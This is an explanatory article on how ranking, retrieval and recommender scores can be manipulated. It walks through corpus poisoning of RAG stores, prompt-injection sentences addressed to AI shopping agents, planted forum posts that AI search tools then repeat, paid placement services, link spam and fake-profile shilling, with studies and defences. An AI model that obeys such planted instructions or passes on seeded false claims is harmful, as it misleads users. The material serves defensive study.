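# Manipulation of the Ranking and Relevance Scores That Decide What AI Systems Read

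## How AI systems score what to read

AI systems that answer questions, recommend products or carry out tasks use only a small part of the material available to them. A scoring component selects that material. This is any part of a system that scores or orders items so that only the top ones are read or used, such as the ranking in a web search engine, the similarity score in a document store, or a download count that puts one add-on above another. Manipulating such a score means raising an item's place without making the item more useful to the person who asked. Web publishers have done this for as long as search engines have counted links, as Google's early link score, PageRank, did. Manipulation can be harder for users to notice in AI systems, because they often see only the finished answer and not a list of results they could judge individually, as they would in a web search.

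AI systems must select what to read because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, called the context window, is measured in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* lists a window of one million tokens for the newest Claude models. Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web, collected 2.16 billion pages in its October 2026 crawl alone. Even if pages averaged only 800 tokens, the window would hold 1,250 of them, or about one in every 1.7 million pages collected. The benefit of a larger window is limited because accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, an effect Anthropic calls context rot. Leaving material out can therefore improve results even when all of it would fit.

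Lists of tools raise the same problem on a smaller scale. An AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, needs a description of each tool before it can use it. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, the descriptions for a typical set of five services take up about 55,000 tokens before any work begins, and Claude picks the right tool less reliably when it has more than 30 to 50 to choose from. Anthropic's remedy is a search tool that looks through a catalogue of up to 10,000 tools and returns five by default. Assistants with long-term memory similarly need a memory score to determine which old notes to bring into a new conversation.

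### From question to answer

Suppose a visitor asks a city's chat assistant when the museum opens on Sundays. The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from passages fetched from a document collection.

Before it receives a question, the system splits each document into chunks, passages short enough to score one by one. The default in OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide is 800 tokens per chunk with an overlap of 400, so each chunk begins halfway through the previous one. A sentence cut off at the end of one chunk therefore appears whole in the next. With these settings, a document of 4,000 tokens becomes nine chunks.

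The system may rewrite the visitor's question before searching. In one of OpenAI's examples, a polite sentence about the height of the main office building becomes "primary office building height". OpenAI's *file search* tool also breaks a complex question into several searches and runs them in parallel. An outsider who correctly guesses the visitor's question may therefore still not know the queries the system runs.

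The retriever, the component that fetches the chunks with the highest scores, now compares the query with the chunks in the store. It can do this by counting words. BM25 (short for Best Matching 25) is a widely used keyword score: a chunk earns points for each query word it contains, more for rare words than for common ones and less for each further repeat, with a correction for length. Or the retriever can compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The usual measure of closeness between a query *q* and a chunk *c* is the cosine of the angle between their two lists:

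$$\cos(q,c)=\frac{\sum_i q_i c_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2}}$$

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show how the scoring works. If the query is (3, 4), a chunk at (4, 3) scores (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and a chunk at (5, 0) scores 15 / 25 = 0.60.

Word overlap and embeddings can rank the same sentences in opposite orders. For the question "When did we go to the moon?", OpenAI compares a sentence that dates the first lunar landing to July 1969 with a sentence about eating a moon cake. The landing sentence scores 0% on a simple word-overlap measure and the moon cake sentence scores 40%. On cosine similarity between embeddings, the landing sentence scores 65% and the moon cake sentence 28%. Neither score measures truth, so a sentence that dated the landing to July 1971 would presumably score about as well as the correct one.

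Many systems run both searches, merge the two rankings, and hand a shortlist to a reranker. This is a slower, more careful model. The retriever works with chunk embeddings that the system computed in advance, without knowing the question, whereas the reranker reads the question and the chunk together. It tends to favour passages that make sense on their own and contain an answer. Last comes the top-k cutoff, the rule that only the *k* highest-scored items go on to the language model. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, write the chain as one selection inside another. With slightly different letters:

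$$C^{*}=\mathrm{Top}_k^{\,\text{rerank}}\big(\mathrm{Top}_n^{\,\text{retrieve}}(C)\big),\qquad y=g(q,C^{*})$$

Here *C* is the set of all chunks, *n* is the length of the retriever's shortlist, *g* is the language model, and *y* is the answer. A chunk that is not in *C*\* has no influence on *y*, whatever its quality.

### Ten passages, three places

Say the museum question produces ten scored passages and *k* is 3. The last two columns give the scores after one passage has gained something.

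| Passage | Source | Score | If D gains 0.02 | If G gains 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tourist office | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| B | Local newspaper | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| C | The museum's own page | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| D | Ticket reseller | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| E | Travel blog | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| F | Hotel guide | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| G | Forum thread | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| H | School trip report | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
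| I | Bus timetable | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| J | Museum in another town | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| | *The model reads* | A, B, C | A, B, D | A, B, C |

A gain of 0.02 lifts the ticket reseller above the museum's own page, which drops out of the three sources the model reads even though its text hasn't changed. If the reseller lists last year's hours, one of the model's three sources is now out of date. A gain of 0.2 moves the forum thread from seventh place to fifth, but the answer doesn't change because the thread is still outside the top three.

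How much a manipulated score helps an item therefore depends on how far the item is from the last one that gets in, which varies from question to question. It also depends on the type of cutoff. OpenAI's product lets developers set a minimum score as well as a maximum number of results. With a minimum of 0.70 and no tight limit on the number of results, C and D would both get in, and the reseller would displace nobody.

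### Reaching the model and changing the answer

A manipulated item must reach the model and then also change its answer, so a place in the top three is not enough by itself. PoisonedRAG, a well-known attack on document stores, already treated these as separate conditions. Luo, Chen and colleagues make the same distinction in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, a November 2026 survey of systems that run many searches and write a long report with citations, arguing that for security purposes "what content is fetched and what content is believed" can fail independently.

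Their own experiment shows that an agent can read and cite a page without adopting its recommendation. They invented five branded products in each of 20 categories, generated honest web pages about them, and had an agent search the pages and recommend a product. They tested the agent with three different language models. Then they added three promotional pages that praised the third-best product as the best overall. The agent read at least one of these pages in every run and cited one or more in at least 99% of runs. It never made the promoted product its top pick when there were 18 honest pages per category, but did so in 6 of 100 runs when there were only six. This is reassuring for subjects with plenty of honest coverage, but less so for obscure ones, where three promotional pages might be most of what there is to read.

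Other studies measure only whether a planted item is retrieved. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested corpus poisoning, which means adding texts to a collection so that the retriever fetches them and they change the answer. They used SciFact, a public test collection of 5,183 scientific documents and 300 queries. For each query, they planted five documents aimed at it, equal to 0.10% of the collection. With BM25 as the retriever, at least one of the five reached the top ten every time. They did not have a language model write answers, so it is unknown how many would have been wrong.

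Once an item reaches the model, it can influence the answer in two ways. In prompt injection, the model treats text in the item as an instruction, such as a hidden line that tells AI assistants which product to name first. The item can also make a plain claim, such as that a museum opens at nine, which the model uses as evidence.

Commands are much easier to defend against than false claims. An honest page about opening hours has little reason to address an AI system, so a filter can look for text that does. In the product experiment, adding one sentence addressed to AI assistants put the promoted product on top in 5% of runs with many honest pages and 1% with few. Luo and colleagues could not distinguish either result from no attack. On the two models they used to test defences, a detector that discarded pages with instructions cut the rate to zero without discarding any honest pages. Such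 a detector cannot catch a wrong opening time, because a false statement is not an instruction. The model must still draw conclusions from what the pages state, and a rule against obeying them does not help it tell false statements from true ones. Even true but distracting evidence lowered the accuracy of search agents, which are models that issue their own web searches and answer from the results, by an average of 5.9 percentage points in one study in the survey.

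### What an outsider can control

Both steps get easier as an outsider gains access to more of the system. Luo and colleagues sort attackers into capability levels. C0 covers failures without an attacker, and C6 covers control of the supply chain, such as the search service or the servers that provide tools. C4 is a user who submits harmful requests and C5 is an observer who watches the agent's searches, so neither affects which items the system selects. The table lists the levels that do, C1 to C3, in rising order and adds two positions for which the survey has no separate level.

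| What the outsider controls | Examples | Level | Studies, of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own page | A company website, a review site | C1 | 23 |
| Someone else's editable page | A forum thread, a wiki article | C2 | 3 |
| A slot in the results | An advertisement, a compromised search service | C3 | 2 |
| An entry in the store | A file in a company's collection, a tool in a registry | none | not counted |
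| A counter that feeds the score | Downloads, ratings, clicks | none | not counted |

A new page has to build its rank from nothing. An established forum thread or wiki article already has a rank, and anyone who edits it benefits from that rank and the site's reputation. Pages like these, which the public can write on, are called user-generated content (UGC). Content placed directly in a results slot bypasses the ranking. An entry in a document store competes with thousands of documents, while a web page competes with billions. Manipulating a counter changes the score directly and leaves no suspicious text to find.

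The capabilities are ordered by reach, not cost. Inflating a public download count may well be cheaper than compromising a search service. The number of studies on a capability is also not a measure of its danger; publishing a page is the easiest capability to assume an attacker has, and none of the 34 studies examines C6.

An attacker's knowledge matters as much as their access. Studies of document stores usually assume that the attacker knows the exact question, and some assume access to the retriever's inner workings. On the open web, an outside attacker knows at most the topic, because the agent writes its own queries and keeps revising them.

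### How studies measure manipulation

The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attacker achieved its aim, as the study defines that aim. Thirty successes in 200 trials give a rate of 15%. The rate depends heavily on the definition. In the product experiment with six honest pages per category, the same 100 runs give a success rate of 100% if the aim was to have a page read, 99% if it was to have one cited, and 6% if it was to get the product recommended.

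A different measure, nDCG@10, describes the quality of the ranking. The letters stand for normalised discounted cumulative gain, here over the first ten results. Each result *i* earns a gain *G* for its relevance, and the formula shrinks that gain as the rank gets worse:

$$\mathrm{DCG@10}=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{G_i}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \mathrm{nDCG@10}=\frac{\mathrm{DCG@10}}{\mathrm{IDCG@10}}$$

Dividing by IDCG@10, the DCG@10 of the best possible order, keeps the result between 0 and 1. *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013), which credits DCG to Järvelin and Kekäläinen, explains that without this division, an easy query with many relevant documents would score higher than a hard one, even if the search engine did no better on it. The cutoff of ten is a convention from web search, where the first page shows ten hits (*Direct Optimization of Ranking Measures*, 2007). The formula also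 works for chunks. *Enhancing Financial Question Answering* (2026), a benchmark on banks' financial statements, sets a chunk's gain to the number of times the correct figure appears in it.

Suppose a query has two relevant documents, each with a gain of 1. If they rank first and second, their discounted gains add up to 1/log₂2 + 1/log₂3 = 1 + 0.631 = 1.631. This is the highest possible total, so nDCG@10 is 1. If five planted documents take the top five places, the relevant documents fall to sixth and seventh. Their total is then 1/log₂7 + 1/log₂8 = 0.356 + 0.333 = 0.689, and nDCG@10 drops to 0.689 / 1.631 = 0.42, even though both are still in the top ten.

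In the SciFact test, with BM25 as the retriever, Sung and colleagues saw nDCG@10 fall from 0.662 to 0.255, while the share of queries with at least one relevant document in the top ten fell only from 80% to 74%. A model that reads all ten passages would still have received most of the genuine evidence, along with the planted text, while one that reads only three would have lost much more of it.

A defence's false-positive rate, the share of legitimate items it wrongly flags, matters because a filter that blocks everything would stop every attack. One defence that Luo and colleagues tested cancels follow-up searches that stray too far from the user's question, and it cancelled 9.1% of the searches in runs without any attack. When manipulation is rare, even a much lower rate can mean removing far more legitimate documents than planted ones. If a filter caught all five planted documents among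 SciFact's 5,183 and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would remove about 52 legitimate documents, or about ten for every planted one.

Success rates are mostly hard to compare across studies, because the 34 studies in the survey use more than ten incompatible measures of success, on collections that range from a few pages to over 70,000. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two rates can be compared fairly only if both estimate the same quantity and measure it accurately. Its examples come from jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse, but the same reasoning applies to any attack.

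In one published comparison, a new method succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. But the new method drew 392 responses to each request and counted the most promising one, while the older method got only one response. The extra tries alone could explain the 58-point gap. If a single try works 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%.

The second condition fails when the judge makes mistakes, and the judge is often another language model. If the true success rate is *α*, the judge recognises a share *TPR* of the real successes and wrongly credits a share *FPR* of the failures, then the expected measured rate is

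$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which exactly half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and a judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured attack success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge overcounts successes on one system and undercounts them on the other.

Attack success rates also depend heavily on the assumed pipeline. Nie and colleagues ran PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, a set of real search questions, with six language models. Without chunking and reranking, the attack succeeded in 86% to 93% of cases, depending on the model. With both steps, it succeeded in 12% to 15%. The higher figures therefore overstate the attack's effectiveness against most commercial systems. Reranking still isn't a dependable defence, because an attack that the same researchers built for the longer pipeline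 succeeded in more than 88% of cases.

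## Web search ranking: from link spam to AI answers

The first web search engines ranked pages mostly by the words on them, which the pages' owners chose. Some owners repeated popular search terms dozens of times or listed every town where they wanted customers. Google calls this keyword stuffing and prohibits it. It also prohibits hidden text, such as white words on a white background, which search engines read but visitors don't see. Scores like BM25 limit how much a page gains by repeating a word, but the owner still controls the words being counted.

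### Counting links as votes

Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, the founders of Google, looked for evidence that a page's owner does not write. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998) they proposed using the links on other people's pages. Their score, PageRank, treats each link as a vote and gives more weight to votes from pages that themselves score highly. In its usual modern form, the PageRank of a page *p* in a web of *N* pages is

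$$PR(p)=\frac{1-d}{N}+d\sum_{q\to p}\frac{PR(q)}{L(q)}$$

The sum covers every page *q* that links to *p*, and *L*(*q*) is the number of links on *q*. The damping factor *d* is usually 0.85. PageRank models someone who browses forever, following a random link on the current page 85% of the time and jumping to a random page the other 15%. A page's PageRank is the share of time this person spends on it.

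Suppose a web has four pages. A tourist office and a museum link to each other, as do a ticket reseller's site and a second site the reseller has set up. Each page gets 0.15 / 4 = 0.0375 from random jumps plus 0.85 times the score of the page that links to it, so all four score 0.25. A page with no incoming links would score only 0.0375, so the reseller has multiplied its score by more than six by exchanging links with its own second site.

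Now the reseller pays the tourist office for a link. The tourist office has two outgoing links, so each one carries half its vote. With *T* for the tourist office, *M* for the museum, *R* for the reseller and *S* for the second site, the scores must satisfy

$$\begin{aligned}T&=0.0375+0.85M, & M&=0.0375+0.425T,\\ R&=0.0375+0.425T+0.85S, & S&=0.0375+0.85R\end{aligned}$$

The solution is *T* = 0.109, *M* = 0.084, *R* = 0.416 and *S* = 0.391. The museum and the reseller receive the same vote from the tourist office, yet the reseller scores about five times as high. The museum links back to the tourist office, which passes half of the museum's vote on to the reseller. The reseller and its second site link only to each other, so a random browser who arrives there can leave only by a random jump. These circular links keep the score that the purchased link brings in from flowing out to other sites.

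A four-page web exaggerates the effect. On a real page with 50 links, each link carries a fiftieth of the page's vote. But new pages cost very little, and each one receives a small share from random jumps that it can pass on. Someone who owns thousands of pages can add those shares together.

### Starting from trusted pages

Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) proposed a remedy in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*. They assumed that good pages seldom link to spam. People check a small set of sites by hand, and the formula then gives the random jumps only to those sites, called seeds:

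$$TR(p)=(1-d)\,s(p)+d\sum_{q\to p}\frac{TR(q)}{L(q)}$$

Here *s*(*p*) is 1 divided by the number of seeds if *p* is a seed, and 0 if it isn't. Trust starts at the seeds and flows along links, shrinking at each step. With fewer than 200 seed sites, the researchers could filter spam out of a significant part of the web.

The table applies both scores to the four pages, with the tourist office as the only seed.

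| Page | PageRank, no bought link | PageRank, bought link | TrustRank, no bought link | TrustRank, bought link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tourist office | 0.250 | 0.109 | 0.541 | 0.235 |
| Museum | 0.250 | 0.084 | 0.459 | 0.100 |
| Ticket reseller | 0.250 | 0.416 | 0 | 0.360 |
| Reseller's second site | 0.250 | 0.391 | 0 | 0.306 |

The reseller's circular links add nothing to its TrustRank score as long as no trusted page links to either site. But a single bought link from the tourist office puts the reseller back at the top. The formula treats a link the same whether an editor chose it, a customer paid for it or a hacker inserted it. It also cannot detect that a spammer has bought a trusted organisation's expired web address. An honest new site scores zero, like the spam, until a trusted page links to it. Neither score measures whether a page's claims are true.

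Search engines have added other defences. Google allows paid links only if the site labels them so that they pass on no ranking credit. Its 2012 Penguin update targeted unnatural patterns of links, and in December 2022 Google extended SpamBrain, its automated spam detector, to link spam.

Other spammers tried to deceive the search engine about the page itself. In cloaking, a server shows the search engine one page and visitors another. In Google's example, the search engine sees a page about travel destinations while visitors see one about discount drugs. Google lowers such sites in its results or removes them. Content farms instead published huge numbers of cheap articles to match popular searches, until Google's Panda update of 2011 lowered the rank of sites with thin content. In its current policy, Google calls such mass production "scaled content abuse" and lists generative AI among the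 ways to do it.

### Visibility inside an answer

When a search tool writes an answer, a page can gain visibility by supplying more of the answer's text as well as by ranking higher. In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2024) coined the term generative engine optimisation (GEO) for writing web content so that AI answers mention or recommend it. They tested nine ways of rewriting a page on a set of 10,000 queries. They measured visibility mainly by the share of an answer's words attributed to the page, giving more weight to words near the top. Adding quotations, statistics or references worked best, raising visibility by as much as 40%, while keyword stuffing had little effect.

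That result is now mainly of historical interest. The language model was far weaker than current ones. The rewritten page was also already among the sources the model received, so the experiment tested how a page changes an answer but not how the page reaches the model.

In 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tried both steps on live products. As Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* recounts, Germain posted a page about the best hot-dog-eating technology journalists on a personal website, which took about 20 minutes. ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search tools then repeated the page's claim to users. According to Gizmodo's *Google's Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI*, the tools credited Germain with winning the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship, an invented title. Germain's page had almost no competition because hardly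 anyone searches for this subject, and a single attempt can't show how often the method succeeds.

### A made-up concept on ten search tools

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured the same thing systematically by putting 120 questions to ten AI search tools, some used mainly in English and some in Chinese. They collected 17,211 citations in March 2026. The 20 most-cited sites supplied from 20.5% to 70.8% of citations, depending on the tool. On average, about eight of a tool's ten most-cited sites let ordinary users publish.

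In April the researchers published 27 articles on sites of this kind, nine each on a concept they had made up, a made-up product, and an opinion in an existing debate about technology. Each article contained distinctive phrases or figures, so the team could recognise its content in an answer even when the answer didn't cite it. They then questioned all ten tools every day for a week.

| Subject | Tools that cited an article | Later answers that cited one | Later answers that repeated its distinctive content |
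|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Made-up product | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| Opinion in an existing debate | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

The last two columns include only answers from the day a tool first cited an article on that subject, so they leave out earlier failures and tools that never cited one. Of all 1,004 answers that week, 17.5% cited an article and 7.5% repeated its distinctive content. The gap between these rates is widest for the made-up product, where answers often cited the articles without adopting their claims. Luo and colleagues saw the same pattern in their shopping agent, which cited promotional pages but seldom recommended the promoted product.

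Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, notes that four English-language tools (ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok and Google's AI search) cited the concept and that the other topics mostly failed. Those failures look less typical after the study's second round, in which the researchers made up ten more topics, including products, places and foods, and published three posts on each. Nine of the ten topics appeared in at least one tool's answers, and five tools cited the median topic. Of 2,100 answers, 32% cited a post.

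Lack of competition is a likelier explanation for what got through than abstractness. Nobody else had written about the made-up topics, while the debate already had plenty of coverage. The made-up product doesn't fit this explanation well, since it was just as new. Shoppers' questions may bring in pages about real rivals, but Liu and colleagues changed the topic, the competition and the type of question together, so they cannot tell which mattered.

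The host site also made a large difference. The researchers wrote five pairs of matching articles about obscure places and posted one of each pair on a site that AI tools often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site surfaced first in all five cases. Among the rarely cited sites, the best result came only after 20 posts. A website the team hosted itself got no citations in a week, even with 40 posts. Germain's page did better on a personal site, perhaps because a working journalist's site already had links and a history.

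A post on a popular site, like an edit to an established Reddit thread, benefits from the site's reputation, much as the reseller benefited from the tourist office's. This happens in ordinary search because, according to Google's policy page, Google generally presumes that a new page matches the quality of the rest of its domain.

The team deleted all 27 articles after 11 days, but some tools were still citing them on day 15, when the measurements ended. A false post may therefore keep appearing in AI answers for days, even if the site takes it down promptly.

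Companies already sell this kind of placement. Liu and colleagues paid one vendor $14 to promote a made-up research topic. The vendor delivered 13 public posts within 28 minutes. Within another hour, one AI tool had cited a post and repeated its invented details. Because they made only one purchase, they could not estimate how often such services work.

### Tests with real products and shops

Obscure subjects are the easiest targets, but some commercial questions are vulnerable too. A marketer writing in Search Engine Land published a list of the best search-optimisation agencies in Sydney and included the marketer's own website. Within two weeks, AI tools were showing the site for such searches. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real ones. Both are single demonstrations,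 and people seldom publicise failed ones. Sellers also rewrite product listings to make AI models more likely to choose them.

A larger test in November 2026 looked at existing shops. The company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands: where to buy them, whether they shipped abroad, and what their regional websites were. The test produced 6,795 answers (Antipov, 2026, *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*). Podqi counted a site as risky if it impersonated a real retailer, revived a defunct one or sold imitations. Such sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*).

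Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% included it without comment and 9% warned against it. If each tool gave a third of the answers, about 9% of all answers showed a risky site and about 5% recommended one. Smaller brands were affected most, and questions about regional websites were among the riskiest. The result for smaller brands fits the other tests, because a small brand has fewer genuine pages to push a fake one out of the results.

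Podqi's test shows how often shoppers are exposed to risky sites, but it does not prove that anyone deliberately manipulated the tools. The operators of fake shops intend to deceive customers, but their sites may rank well without any extra effort to influence the ranking. A shop that copies a brand's name and product descriptions will match a question about the brand, and a revived website may keep links that the old retailer earned honestly. Determining whether ordinary search is any safer would require a comparison on the same questions.

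### Google's rule and its enforcement

On May 15, 2026, Google added a mention of AI to the opening definition in its spam policies. Spam still means "techniques used to deceive users or manipulate our Search systems into featuring content prominently", but the examples now include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google described the edit in its changelog as clarifying "that our spam policies also apply to generative AI responses in Google Search" (quoted in PPC Land, 2026).

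The edit made explicit that the existing rules, including those on link spam and cloaking, cover AI Overviews (the summaries above Google's results) and AI Mode (Google's conversational search). It added no new prohibitions, and the penalties are still a lower rank or removal from the results. The policy doesn't cover answers in ChatGPT or Perplexity, the two tools that showed risky shops most often in Podqi's test.

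Enforcement has usually come well after the rules. Google announced a policy against sites that rent out their reputation in March 2024 and began enforcing it by hand that May, but was still developing automatic detection in 2025. Marketers had publicly described a simple way to manipulate AI answers a year before the rule changed. A company published a list that ranked itself first, and AI Overviews repeated the claim. *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that when an interviewer asked about such lists in October 2026, Google's John Mueller replied that its systems would eventually catch up. His answer suggests the tactic still worked at least some of the time.

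Google has meanwhile increased its general efforts against spam. At an event described in *Google Search Spam Updates Use AI To Find AI Spam* (Schwartz, 2026), Google attributed the many spam updates of 2026 to the growth in new content and said it was using AI to catch more spam. *Google tells sites to manually factcheck all AI content before publishing* (Rijo, 2026) suggests that the September update may be connected to new guidance that people should check AI-written text, down to page titles. The number of updates does not show how much manipulation of AI answers Google has stopped.

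Public posting sites are a particularly difficult case. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, June 2026) cites a Cornell Tech paper on why manipulation is difficult to stop at the source. Google can demote a spammer's own website with little harm to anyone else, but demoting a large forum because of a few planted posts would also bury thousands of honest discussions. Google's rule against borrowed reputation therefore exempts sites designed for user-generated content, although its other spam rules still apply to them.

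### Ordinary editing or spam

Marketers can reasonably argue that much GEO is ordinary editing. The rewrites that worked best in the original study added references, quotations and statistics, which a good editor might also ask for. Similarly, a museum that states its Sunday hours clearly helps both visitors and AI systems. Of the 13 GEO providers Liu and colleagues surveyed, most advertised monitoring of AI answers and help with writing, while only a minority offered to place posts across many sites. Google evidently accepts some optimisation, since it published a guide to appearing in AI search on the same day it changed the spam policy.

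Google judges pages mainly by their purpose and their value to the reader. It prohibits producing many pages "for the primary purpose of manipulating search rankings and not helping users", whether people or machines write them. It allows text that opens when a visitor clicks on it, but not text that only a search engine can find. According to PPC Land, Google and Bing have warned that a separate version of a page made only for AI crawlers, the programs that collect pages for AI systems, counts as cloaking. PPC Land also quotes Google's advice that seeking "inauthentic mentions" across the web "isn't as helpful as it might seem". Lily Ray, a search specialist at Amsive, publicly asked whether that advice covers mentions that brands buy or trade.

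It is hard to judge a page's purpose from the page alone. A list that ranks its own publisher first may be visible to everyone, accurate about prices and useful to some readers, and still exist mainly to influence AI answers. Liu and colleagues advise against labelling any single page as paid GEO without outside evidence. They suggest looking for patterns across many posts, such as near-identical text, closely spaced publication times and accounts that suddenly change subject. They have not tested these signals as a defence, so the false-positive rate is unknown. An honest company announcing a new product on several sites at once could easily produce the first two patterns.

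## Recommender systems: fake profiles and coordinated activity

A recommender system picks films, products or videos for people who may not have searched for anything. Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts how much a person will like an item from the ratings of people with similar tastes. A rating can be a number of stars, a purchase, a click or a video watched to the end. Anyone who can open accounts can add ratings. Researchers call it a shilling attack when someone uses fake accounts to promote or bury an item.

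### Predicting a rating from similar people

The classic method is user-based. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, give the predicted rating of user *u* for item *i* as

$$p_{u,i}=\bar r_u+\frac{\sum_{v} w_{u,v}\,(r_{v,i}-\bar r_v)}{\sum_{v}|w_{u,v}|}$$

Here $\bar r_u$ is the average rating *u* has given, and $w_{u,v}$ is the correlation between the ratings of *u* and *v*. The sum covers *u*'s neighbours, the *k* users most similar to *u* who have rated the item. Subtracting each neighbour's average corrects for people who rate everything generously or harshly.

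Suppose a travel site wants to predict what Ana would think of a boat tour. The last column gives the correlation between each person's ratings and Ana's over the three places they have both rated.

| Person | Museum | Castle | Zoo | Boat tour | Own average | Similarity to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 3 | 1 | ? | 3.0 | |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Carla | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
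| Dan | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | −1.0 |

Lam and Riedl's version ignores people with negative correlations, so Dan drops out. Ben rated the tour 1.5 points below his own average and Carla rated it exactly at hers. The prediction is

$$3.0+\frac{1.0\times(-1.5)+0.5\times 0}{1.0+0.5}=2.0$$

Suppose a new account has a similarity of 1.0 to Ana and rates the tour 1.5 points above its own average. It cancels out Ben's influence, and the prediction rises to 3.0. With two such accounts the prediction is 3.4, and with ten it is 4.2. The prediction rises even though Ana, Ben and Carla haven't changed their ratings, because the formula treats fake accounts the same as real ones.

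The effect is even stronger when a system relies on a single neighbour. *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, by Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, gives an example in which a reader's predicted rating for a book rises from 2 to 5 because a fake profile has become the closest match.

### A hundred fake users among 7,463

Real systems have far more genuine users to offset the fake ones. O'Mahony and colleagues showed that fake profiles could raise or lower predictions in user-based systems. Lam and Riedl later compared methods, using 999,799 ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users from MovieLens, a film recommender that their research group runs. They added 25, 50 or 100 fake users to promote 22 chosen films, which ranged from unreleased titles to old favourites. Some fake profiles were basic, while others drew on more public information about the films.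 The table gives the average rise in the predicted rating of the chosen films, on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Fake users | User-based, basic profiles | User-based, informed profiles | Item-based, basic profiles | Item-based, informed profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.50 | 1.03 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 1.19 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 1.30 | 0.07 | 0.47 |

In the user-based system, 25 informed profiles, equal to about 0.3% of the genuine users, added a full point. Increasing the number to 100 added only about another quarter of a point.

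Half of all searches for recommendations on MovieLens ended within the first 40 films, so Lam and Riedl also counted how many of the 22 films appeared in a user's top 40. In the user-based system, a hundred informed profiles raised the average from 0.57 films to about 11.5, an increase of 1,918%. In the item-based system, the average started at 0.24 and never rose above about 0.8 in the promotion tests. The basic profiles produced that maximum even though they had raised the average prediction by only 0.07, presumably because some films were already close to the cutoff.

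### Why item-based methods held up better

An item-based system compares items instead of people. It looks for items that users have rated in a similar pattern to the target and averages the person's own ratings of them:

$$p_{u,i}=\frac{\sum_j s_{i,j}\,r_{u,j}}{\sum_j |s_{i,j}|}$$

Here $s_{i,j}$ is the similarity between items *i* and *j*. If the boat tour has a similarity of 0.2 to the museum, 0.2 to the castle and 0.6 to the zoo, Ana's predicted rating is 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. Fake accounts can change the three similarities but not Ana's ratings. They also supply only some of the ratings used to calculate each similarity, and genuine users supply the rest.

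This protection has limits. When Lam and Riedl used 100 informed profiles to demote the films instead, appearances in the top 40 fell by 75% in the user-based system and by 71% in the item-based one. The films were already rare in item-based lists, so they lost fewer appearances there. Basic profiles meant to demote the films in the item-based system increased their appearances by 333%, for reasons the researchers could not fully explain. Mobasher and colleagues later showed that promotion can also succeed against an item-based system if it targets a group of users with similar tastes, such as horror fans, who may be the only audience a horror film's producer wants to reach.

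New and obscure items were the easiest to promote in the user-based system. The fewer ratings a film already had, the further an attack could generally lift it. New items are also the ones their makers most want to promote. Search tools are similarly vulnerable on subjects that few people have written about.

The attacks raised the system's average prediction error by at most 0.023 points, because 22 films contribute little to an average over thousands. An operator who watched only that average could easily miss an attack, although Lam and Riedl note that researchers sometimes treat improvements of a similar size as significant when comparing methods. Their fake users would have been easy to catch in another way, since each rated almost every film in the collection.

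### Defences and what they cost newcomers

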